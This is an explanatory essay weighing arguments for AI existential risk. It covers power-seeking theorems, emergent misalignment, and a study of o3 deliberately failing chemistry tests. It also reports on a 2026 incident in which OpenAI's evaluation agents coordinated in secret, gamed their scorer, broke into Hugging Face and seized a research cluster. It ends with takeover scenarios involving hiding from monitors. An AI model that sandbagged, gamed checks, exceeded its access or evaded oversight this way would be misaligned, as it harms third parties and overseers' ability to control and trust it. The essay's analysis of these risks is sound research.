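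This is literally true but proves little, because nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody has seen one with good or bad goals. El Louadi adds that sixty years without any sign of the predicted events should make us more sceptical. But a missing sign counts against a theory only if it should have appeared by now. AI agents that can work alone for days are very new, so for most of those sixty years there was little reason to expect one.

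El Louadi says he would accept "concrete, replicable evidence of the required capabilities and failure modes". Systems far weaker than a superintelligence can provide such evidence. Some already existed when he wrote, and more came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one outcome, and the right to a choice of three. We don't know what the agent wants, so we give each of the four outcomes a random reward. Each is equally likely to get the highest reward, so the best outcome is behind the right door three times in four. With a thousand outcomes behind it, the right door would be the better choice about 99.9 percent of the time.

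Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general version of this. They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a limited number of states by choosing actions, and collects a reward in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy can beat. They defined the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve goals from there, averaged over many possible goals:

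power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

- s is the state the agent is in.
- R(s) is the reward for being in that state now. The formula subtracts it because the agent can no longer do anything about it.
- V(s) is the total reward that an optimal policy would collect from s onwards.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 percent of its value.

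The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, because one such number averages 1/2. A state with a choice of three permanent outcomes has a power of 3/4, because the best of three such numbers averages 3/4.

The theorem doesn't depend on drawing rewards at random. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be distributed among the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the largest reward behind the right-hand door. Turner and colleagues showed that the same reasoning works whenever one part of an environment contains a copy of another part plus something more. Many environments in which someone can switch the agent off have this structure, because being off is one dead end while staying on leaves many outcomes open. In such environments, most reward functions make it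 optimal to keep options available.

The theorem answers a common objection from sceptics such as LeCun, who had argued that people who expect machines to seek power are projecting human instincts onto them. In the theorem, an agent prefers to keep its options open because of the layout of its environment, so it would have this preference even without instincts.

An optimal agent doesn't always move to the state with the most power. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a small environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the others.

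### From optimal agents to trained networks

Turner and colleagues used optimal policies to formalise "highly intelligent agents", and left extending their results to trained systems for later work. That is a large step, because although a program can play noughts and crosses optimally, nobody has an optimal policy for running a business or winning a war.

It is also unclear whether a trained network pursues reward at all. The agent in the theorem maximises a reward function, but in training, reward is a signal that an algorithm uses to adjust the network's weights. The finished network may contain nothing that aims at it. Turner made this argument himself in a 2022 essay, and he has since warned people not to treat his theorem as evidence about trained networks. Similarly, a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting at the kerb may simply form the habit of sitting at kerbs, although some dogs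 do learn to seek out biscuits.

Developers don't choose goals at random, either. If a company reliably trained its systems to switch off when told to, it wouldn't matter that most conceivable goals would be better served by staying on. A defender of the doom argument can reply that training may not be that reliable. If many different goals would have produced the same good behaviour in training, we can ask how a system would act in a new situation under most of those goals. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind did this in 2023 and showed that, under simplifying assumptions, a trained agent would probably avoid being shut down. Nobody has established how well real networks fit those assumptions.

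Philosophers have questioned how much the mathematics would prove even for ideal agents. In 2024, J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out how an agent with randomly chosen desires would act. He found that it would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more options later. He found no tendency for it to gather resources or improve itself, and concluded that the results support Bostrom's fears weakly at best. Thorstad, the critic of the intelligence explosion, has argued that the leading theorems about power-seeking face five challenges.

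In Turner's theorem, "power" means having options, which an agent can gain without taking anything from anybody. A hiker who stays on a ridge with three paths down has more power in this sense than one who has already taken a path. To disempower humanity, an agent would have to gain options by removing ours. It might do so if it needed the same land or electricity as we do, but that depends on facts about the world that the theorem leaves out.

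The theorem is settled mathematics, and it gives instrumental convergence a firmer basis than Bostrom's examples did. Researchers disagree about whether it describes the networks that companies train, and more proofs about ideal agents are unlikely to resolve that disagreement.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported an experiment in which they further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with some code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or AI.

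The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In some answers the model wrote that AI should enslave humans, and in others it named leading Nazis as ideal dinner guests. On a wider set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. Betley and his colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

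In control experiments, they found no such effect when they trained the model on secure code, or when they kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a computer security class. Learning to write insecure code was not enough to cause the change, which seems to have come from examples in which the assistant quietly harmed someone who trusted it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in one of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, so it isn't limited to one developer's models.

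Before publishing, the team gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. This gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that nobody can predict what training will produce. If specialists can't foresee how 6,000 examples will affect a model that anyone can test, their confidence about a superintelligence, whether optimistic or pessimistic, deserves less weight.

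Later work makes the effect look easier to repair. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on a small number of correct examples suppressed it, even when those examples came from a different subject, but warns that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove. It also reports that models that had learned to cheat on programming problems became more deceptive in general and more inclined to sabotage human oversight. This is a more realistic way for misalignment to start than training on deliberately harmful code, because a company can easily reward cheating by accident.

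Researchers have also become a little better at predicting this misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe it as broad but uneven, affecting some questions much more than others. They found that a model's internal activity before the bad training could help predict which questions would later get bad answers. They also looked for a training schedule that would teach the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, but found no strong example.

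It is settled that narrow training can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training, because several groups have reproduced the effect. But the affected models answered most questions normally. A model that praises dictators in one answer out of five and is helpful in the other four doesn't look like an agent with a hidden plan, and an agent that was good at hiding its plans would not have talked openly about enslaving humanity.

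### Tests for covert behaviour

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception, looked for hidden plans more directly. In September 2025 it published a study with OpenAI on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. In one test, a model came across a document saying the company would not release any model that did too well at chemistry. OpenAI's o3 sometimes responded by deliberately getting chemistry questions wrong.

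The researchers used 26 tests with more than 180 settings. They then trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to read a set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting.

| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The training reduced covert actions about thirtyfold. These rates come from situations designed to tempt the models, so they are weak evidence of how often a model deceives people in ordinary use.

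Part of the improvement may also come from the models recognising that they were being tested. After the training, their written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test more often. When the researchers increased the models' recognition of tests, covert actions became rarer, and when they reduced it, covert actions became more common. The study therefore provides evidence that training can reduce deception, but also that tests may overstate the reduction.

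### Chimpanzees and AI scheming

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argued in July 2025 that researchers studying AI "scheming" were repeating a mistake from the 1960s and 1970s, when psychologists taught sign language to chimpanzees and read too much into the animals' signs. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and people took this as a new phrase for an animal she had no sign for. But she might just have been naming the water and the bird separately. Herbert Terrace taught signs to another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and at first thought Nim was making sentences. When he studied the recordings, he found that Nim was mostly copying his teachers or responding to their cues.

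Summerfield and his colleagues found similar weaknesses in studies of AI. Researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often leave out control conditions, and assume what they are trying to prove by using words such as "pretend". They also lack a clear theory of what scheming is. For example, if an experimenter tells a model to pursue its goal at all costs and the model then behaves ruthlessly, it may only be following instructions.

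This criticism is fair for some well-known demonstrations, but it applies less to Betley's study, which had good controls and did not involve telling the model to misbehave. It also applies less to the study by Apollo and OpenAI, which reported rates over many settings instead of a few memorable transcripts, although the researchers still had to judge which actions were deliberate.

Defenders of the research can also say that harmful behavior is dangerous whatever causes it. If a program empties a bank account because it is imitating thieves in its training data, the money is still gone. This argument works well for judging whether a given system is safe to use today, but less well for predicting what a more capable system would do. An agent with a stable aim will find new ways around obstacles, while an imitator may stop when the situation no longer resembles what it is imitating. The evidence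 supports the claim that present models sometimes act covertly in tests, but whether they do so in pursuit of lasting goals of their own is contested.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. Nobody had designed the situation as a test of misalignment. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were breaking in.

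OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack. Each agent received software with a known weakness and had to use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products.

Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the test's programs can't be broken in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before the incident none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

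METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the stuck agents found a way to leave messages for each other in software they shared. Within a few days, about 1,200 agents were using this message board, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents assigned work to others. Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task without solving it.

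The agents could have submitted those flags and received full marks. But they had read the published paper about the test and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version didn't check this. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 of them took part. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

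### What the agents were after

Early reports assumed that the agents were stealing answers. Fortune (2026), writing in late July, explained that they had been looking for solutions in Hugging Face's data, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR came to a different view of the motive after reading the agents' written reasoning. It examined 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, and most of them gave several reasons:

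| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. METR cautions that an AI model did this sorting, that people had no time to check it carefully, and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. "Motive" here means a pattern in the text the agents produced while they worked, and Summerfield's group urges caution with this kind of evidence.

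Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but only a few stopped or refused to take part. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, because it regarded this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). In its search, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

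The agents were sometimes deceptive, mostly toward the automatic scorer. They falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though METR found only small and obvious trials of this, and very little reasoning about how to deceive people. This is reassuring about these agents' aims but less so about their abilities, since a human investigator would have been reading the same transcripts.

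Bostrom's theory fits some of this behaviour well. Access, information and login details are useful for almost any goal, and the agents pursued them only to get a pass mark. Survival is also on his list, but it fits less well. Agents volunteered for experiments that would end their own runs because the results might help the rest. Most gave up little, since they had little time left or thought they had already failed, but at least one agreed with a very large budget remaining. Bostrom could say that sacrificing one agent is still a sensible means to an end if agents treat the group's success as their own, but then nobody can assume that each agent will try to preserve itself.

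### How far to trust the account

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period they could examine, in practice 7 to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. They couldn't question the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the rest, to analyse it. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR also admits that it might not have noticed if Sol had lied.

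Commenters on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that a report produced under such conditions isn't independent. METR says in the report that it discloses any removal by OpenAI of material important to METR's conclusions. The basic facts don't depend on METR, since OpenAI, which had reason to play the incident down, gives much the same account and calls it a "warning shot".

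The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that before the incident METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic's agents had also escaped their test environments to cheat. METR adds that other companies' agents have set up their own message boards.

### Andrew Ng and Ajeya Cotra on the same event

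Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Coursera, told a conference in New Delhi that the break-in came down to "engineering problems to be solved", according to NDTV Profit (2026), and he sees nothing apocalyptic in it. He compared AI to aviation, where nobody can control an aeroplane perfectly but engineers have made flying very safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. He thinks companies play up the dangers of AI to attract investors and to persuade governments to restrict their competitors.

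OpenAI's findings give him a good deal of support. When the company ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software of its ordinary products, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It already monitored many of its models' written reasoning, but not in these tests. By its own account, the monitoring system it uses now, which it improved with hindsight, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. An internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. Better tests and working alarms would probably have prevented the incident.

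The comparison with aviation is weak in one respect, because AI agents can find ways around a repair and a crack in a wing can't. On 6 July OpenAI rebuilt the software that its agents had been misusing, which erased the first message board. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate. Engineers know how to deal with adversaries, as banks deal with fraud, but the work never ends and doesn't always succeed.

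Ng also said that nobody blames a hammer for a dent in a wall, and that we should hold people responsible for what their AI does. He is right about responsibility, since OpenAI decided which safeguards to leave off. But the hammer comparison doesn't fully explain the break-in, because nobody at OpenAI directed the agents to target Hugging Face.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately, but found more than a thousand working together. She fears that a group of agents could next hide inside an AI company for months. They could recruit newer models, disable the monitoring and gradually gain control of the company's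 research, while governments came to depend on the same systems. In August 2026, she thought agents would probably be able to establish such a hidden group within six months.

Cotra's forecast has a date, so it can be proved wrong. Her "50 percent" is harder to assess, because there is no way to measure how close a takeover is. The remaining steps, such as hiding from people who are looking and keeping a plan going for months, could be much harder than the ones the agents have already taken. She acknowledges that these agents weren't trying very hard to hide.

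LessWrong's editors wrote that "that which has been observed was already predicted long ago", and Bostrom did describe in 2012 how a dull goal could lead a machine to seek access and resources that its makers never meant it to have. But a successful prediction favours a theory only if rival theories predicted something else. Someone who believes that companies trained their models too hard to pass tests would also have expected the break-in. OpenAI found that complicated cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had rewarded it. The break-in therefore doesn't show whether the agents had goals of their own or had learned too strong a habit of seeking high scores. It is still strong evidence against El Louadi's 2025 claim that current models have none of the properties a catastrophe would require.

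### What the evidence reaches

This evidence most strengthens premise 4 of the doom argument, that an AI's goals may not be ours. Experiments, company reports and outside investigators all agree that training can produce behaviour that developers neither wanted nor foresaw, so that point is settled. The evidence also supports the claim that capable agents will seek access and information as a means to ordinary goals. Real systems have done this without being asked, but most were agents already doing hacking tasks. Extending the claim to much more capable systems in other kinds of work is an extrapolation.

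None of this shows that a superintelligence would have lethal goals, a stronger claim that remains contested. The agents at Hugging Face gave no sign of aiming to harm anyone, and some held back when they recognised a risk of serious damage. One found that it could have shut down or deleted some of the company's working machines and decided against it on ethical grounds, though it carried on with the intrusion. People who fear superintelligence will answer that indifference is enough to kill us if the machine is powerful enough. That answer depends on premise 5, the step from intelligence to physical power. The incident provides no evidence for or against that premise, because everything the agents did took place on computers.

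The evidence is mixed on premise 6, that people would not stop such a system in time. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, two days after the main attack began. OpenAI didn't notice unusual activity until 19 July or connect it with Hugging Face until the next day. By then, the agents had gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. People did stop them, but these agents had made little effort to avoid notice. Whether people could stop agents that were trying to stay hidden is untested.

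Repeating the experiment under better conditions would tell us more than arguing further about this one. If companies fix their tests, turn on their monitoring and reward agents for admitting that a task is impossible, Ng's view implies that such incidents should become rare and stay rare as models improve. If the incidents continue despite these changes, and the agents involved put more effort into hiding from people, Cotra's reading will be much harder to dismiss.

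## The RAND extinction study and what an AI would need from the physical world

The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted only on computers. Premise 5 of the doom argument is that an AI could also gain enough physical power to kill or disempower humanity. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the think tank RAND examined the most extreme case in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

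### Nuclear war, pathogens and a hotter planet

The L.A. Times column quotes Vermeer as calling extinction forecasts "prophecies". Vermeer describes the study's method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis, which was falsifiable because one convincing scenario would have been enough. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, since survivors might rebuild.

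The RAND team concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads held by nine countries. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. This finding is more optimistic than the common view, reported by Scripps News, that nuclear weapons could kill off all human life. It is also an extrapolation, because nobody has observed the climate after a nuclear war.

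The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors out of 8.2 billion, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994 percent. The team thought engineered pathogens might be almost 100 percent lethal, but communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that it could not determine whether such pathogens were a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility".

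The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet with manufactured greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could leave nowhere habitable. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, according to the RAND team, because people could move towards the poles. The team called deliberate heating "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said it was unclear what AI would contribute to it.

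The study therefore weakened the hypothesis, though the headlines didn't always reflect that. The L.A. Times column says the RAND researchers thought extinction threats should probably be ruled out. Their published conclusion is that extinction would not be plausible unless somebody intended it, and that even then the obstacles would be large.

In all three scenarios, the team found that an AI would need four things:

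- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Without all four, they concluded, the attempt would fail. Vermeer accepts that someone might build an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

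Of the four requirements, the objective of causing extinction is the most open to dispute. People wiped out the dodo without setting out to, by hunting it and bringing rats and pigs to its island. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a sceptical 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, lists competition for resources, overhunting and changes to the environment as the ways one species destroys another, and none of these requires a wish to destroy anybody. Soares likewise expects an indifferent AI to kill people by using up the space and energy they need. The RAND team's condition may well hold for a pandemic or a secret chemical industry, but they did not examine an AI that killed people as a side effect of its own growth. Such an AI would need far more industry than the RAND scenarios do, which makes the other three requirements harder to meet.

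### Extinction with no deadline

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* that the RAND team had made a basic mistake, since conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, with some nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one death for every 8,000 people in the country. The Observatory argues that once an AI had taken control in the same way, it could cause extinction by any means and "over any timespan". A comment under the post adds that there would be "no hurry", since the AI would have billions of years.

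This reply weakens two of RAND's requirements. An AI in secure control would no longer have to hide. It could also keep its human maintainers alive until it had machines to replace them, so it would not have to survive the collapse of the power grid that a pandemic would cause.

The reply explains much less well how the AI would gain control. The Dutch surrendered after the 1,150 deaths because the German army was already inside the country and had aircraft ready to bomb other cities. An AI would first have to acquire such force. The occupation ended after five years, when outside armies drove the Germans out. An AI could not rely on people to stay beaten unless it held power nearly everywhere.

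The Observatory suggests that an AI could manipulate people through the media or hack banks and hire help. It admits that this is speculative and that calculation would do little to prove or disprove it. Its best point is that RAND studied only extinction. A machine could control humanity permanently without making it extinct, and RAND's study doesn't estimate how likely that is.

### Calculation and physical power

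Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech and calls AGI a myth, thinks the fear of AI doom rests entirely on misunderstandings. "Computer scientists often aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology," he told Georgia Tech's news service. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, he attributes this fear to three fallacies: that machines can have general intelligence, that they have goals of their own as people do, and that superior calculation brings unlimited physical power.

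The last of these bears on premise 5, and his view has some historical support. In January 2020, Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, but testing the vaccine and setting up production took until December. A designer a thousand times faster would have saved a few days out of eleven months. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the general point, in an exchange with the writer Scott Alexander, that any intelligent system is limited by what it can learn through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that his argument needs only the premise that AI keeps getting more intelligent until it passes us. That answers people who doubt that machines will surpass humans, but it doesn't show that a more intelligent AI could get experimental results faster.

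Xing, the Carnegie Mellon professor who asked for physical evidence, told Scripps News that blueprints for chemical weapons are on the internet. He said the weapons are still rare because laws and police control the supply chains.

Mueller's word "unlimited" overstates the power an AI would need, though, which makes the argument he criticizes easier to attack. An AI would need only more power than people could resist, and it would not have to supply the force itself, just as a general relies on soldiers. Software can also do physical damage directly. The Stuxnet worm wrecked equipment at an Iranian nuclear facility by taking over the machinery that ran it. Khlaaf points out that somebody had to carry the worm in on a USB drive because the facility had no connection to the internet. She rightly regards this separation as a serious barrier for AI, but in Iran one person was enough to get past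 it.

Intelligence can't substitute for factories and experiments, but an AI might use it to gain control of factories that already exist. How much the AI could then do depends on how long it would still need the people who run them.

### Chips, electricity and repairs

At present an AI would need people for almost everything. Richards and colleagues list what would have to be fully automated before an AI could do without us: mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data centres, internet cables and the trade that connects them.

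Chips are the tightest bottleneck. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, most of them in Taiwan. It prints their finest patterns with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Each machine has around 100,000 parts from a long chain of suppliers. An AI that lost access to this network could keep using the chips it had, but it could not replace them.

Chips do fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of them in 2024, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Software restarted it nearly every time with little human help, but people still had to replace the broken parts.

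Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, around 1.5 percent of the world's supply. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, day and night, from power stations that need fuel, spare parts and staff. The largest AI data centre in operation, according to a ranking that Epoch AI published in September 2026, is Colossus 2, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts:

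946,000,000 ÷ 20 = 47,300,000

At full capacity, that one site draws as much power as 47 million brains, roughly one for every person in Spain. That isn't the power used by a single machine mind, because a data centre may serve millions of users at once or spend months training a new model. A brain also needs a body, and a person needs heating and transport. Still, the brain shows that matter can think on very little power.

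Richards and colleagues infer from this that a superintelligence would want to preserve us, because we would matter to it as oxygen-producing plants matter to us. But people depend on plants and still cut down forests, and a dairy farmer depends on cows without letting them run the farm. Dependence gives an AI a reason to keep enough people working, but not to leave them in charge. That reason would disappear if machines could do the work.

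### How far hardware is from the physical limit

A sceptic might hope that physics will keep AI tied to enormous power stations. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found a minimum for the energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = k × T × ln 2

- E is the energy in joules.
- k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, which relates temperature to energy.
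- T is the temperature above absolute zero, about 300 degrees in a warm room.
- ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. It appears because a bit has two possible states.

Erasing a bit sets it to zero, whether it was a one or a zero before. This lowers the bit's entropy, so by the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of the surroundings must rise, which it does through the release of heat. At room temperature, erasing one bit releases at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physicists in France confirmed this minimum in 2012 by moving a microscopic glass bead between two positions in a laser trap.

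A recent AI chip uses about 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one step of arithmetic. Suppose that each step erases 1,000 bits, a generous allowance. Landauer's minimum for the step is then 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the chip uses about 170,000 times as much. At that minimum, all of Colossus 2's computing would take about 5.6 kilowatts, the power of two or three electric kettles. The limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased none could in theory use even less energy.

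Nobody knows how to build a practical machine near this limit, and real chips spend much of their energy moving data around. If efficiency doubled every two years, closing the 170,000-fold gap would take about 35 years. Landauer's limit therefore allows machines far more efficient than today's, but doesn't make them likely soon. AI now needs giant data centres because of how engineers build chips, not because of a law of nature. An AI that needed only a few kilowatts would be far easier to hide.

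### Acting through people

An AI without a body could get people to act for it. Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, told Scripps News that people already ask AI which laboratory experiments to run, and that he can easily imagine a much more strategic system tricking someone into doing harm.

There is now good evidence that AI can persuade people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations make this stronger than earlier evidence from opinion surveys, because people gave something up.

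Giving money when asked is still a long way from helping with a crime. An AI could make up for a low success rate by trying many people. If one person in 100,000 agreed to something plainly dangerous, ten million conversations would produce 100 helpers. The other 9,999,900 people would have refused, and some of them would call the police or a newspaper, so an AI that has to stay hidden can't recruit this way.

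An AI would do better with helpers who didn't know what they were helping with. Companies already employ contractors who never learn what their piece of work is for, and an AI with money could hire them the same way. Criminals have long used this method to move stolen goods. Nobody has tested how complicated a harmful project an AI could divide up this way before somebody noticed.

Even people willing to help an AI may be unable to carry out its instructions. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants worked for eight weeks on a series of standard biology tasks, 77 of them with AI models and the internet and 76 with the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet-only group.

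This fits Xing's view that written instructions don't replace practical skill. But the numbers are so small that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. If AI had doubled the success rate, about ten people in that group would have finished instead of five, and chance can easily create or hide a gap of that size. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance.

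The larger problem is that the volunteers used models from the middle of 2025. At the usual estimate of four months per doubling, the length of the computer tasks that AI can finish has grown about sixteenfold since then. Laboratory coaching may not have improved nearly as fast, since a model can't feel how someone is holding a pipette. But nobody has published a similar trial with 2026 models, so the result is good evidence about what beginners gained from AI in 2025 but not about what they would gain now. It is even weaker evidence about an AI that hired trained biologists.

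### Acting through robots

An AI with robots would not need to persuade anyone. Soares told Scripps News that robots able to build power plants, factories and more robots would be "a new mechanical life form", and that people might cross the point of no return without noticing.

A simple calculation illustrates his worry about robots building robots. If 1,000 robots could each build one copy of themselves a year, and the copies did the same, there would be more than a billion after twenty years. But the doubling works only if the robots can make every part. If they could make everything except their chips, the number of new robots would depend on how many chips people agreed to supply, and people could stop even a 99 percent automated economy by withholding them.

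Existing robots are nowhere near this. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024. Most of them repeat a few movements, such as welding or lifting, in places that engineers have arranged around them. Scripps News notes that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling the humanoid robot Optimus to consumers, a more modest goal than having the robots build one another. Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that robotics would keep lagging behind AI, because developers can copy software almost instantly and test it automatically, while hardware takes time and material.

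A missed launch date is weak evidence about what is possible in ten years. AI's progress on the ARC games took only months, and better AI should make robots easier to control. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks that generally capable robots "may not actually be that far off". Manufacturing is a better reason for doubt, because improving the software that controls robots doesn't produce the motors, gears and batteries they need. A software company can release an improved model to every customer overnight, but a million new robots would have to be built.

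### Whether physical steps give people time to intervene

If an AI has to act through the physical world to cause harm, people may be able to notice beforehand. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Richards and colleagues find such checkpoints in each major step towards an automated economy, in building autonomous weapons and in every expansion of AI infrastructure, since someone has to build the data centers.

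The ban on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, shows how well monitoring can work. Governments had agreed to end production worldwide by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that the amount of one banned gas in the air was falling too slowly, and concluded that someone was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year. Others traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions soon dropped. RAND's heating scenario would take well over 10,000 times that much gas, so it would be very hard to hide. But the illegal releases had begun around 2012, so even good monitoring took about six years to detect them.

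Carbon dioxide is a less comforting case. Scientists have measured it continuously since 1958, yet annual emissions have roughly quadrupled. Everyone could see the power stations being built, but they were useful, and no single one stood out as the one to stop. AI infrastructure is much more like those power stations. Data centres the size of Colossus 2 are easy to see, and companies announce them proudly. When factory owners replace their last human workers, they will probably describe it as good for business.

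A checkpoint helps only if people recognize the danger, can still stop it and are willing to accept the losses from doing so. Those losses grow over time. A hospital that uses AI to read scans can switch it off today and call in its radiologists, but not ten years after the last one has retired. OpenAI's failure to act on warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in is also a reason not to assume that people will respond to them.

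The checkpoints argument is therefore strong against the story in which an AI escapes and secretly builds an industry from nothing, but much weaker if people themselves hand over laboratories, factories and power grids, one profitable step at a time. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on powerful greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics. These measures would help in either case, because each removes something that a hostile AI or a hostile government could use. He doesn't want to halt AI, because people value its benefits.

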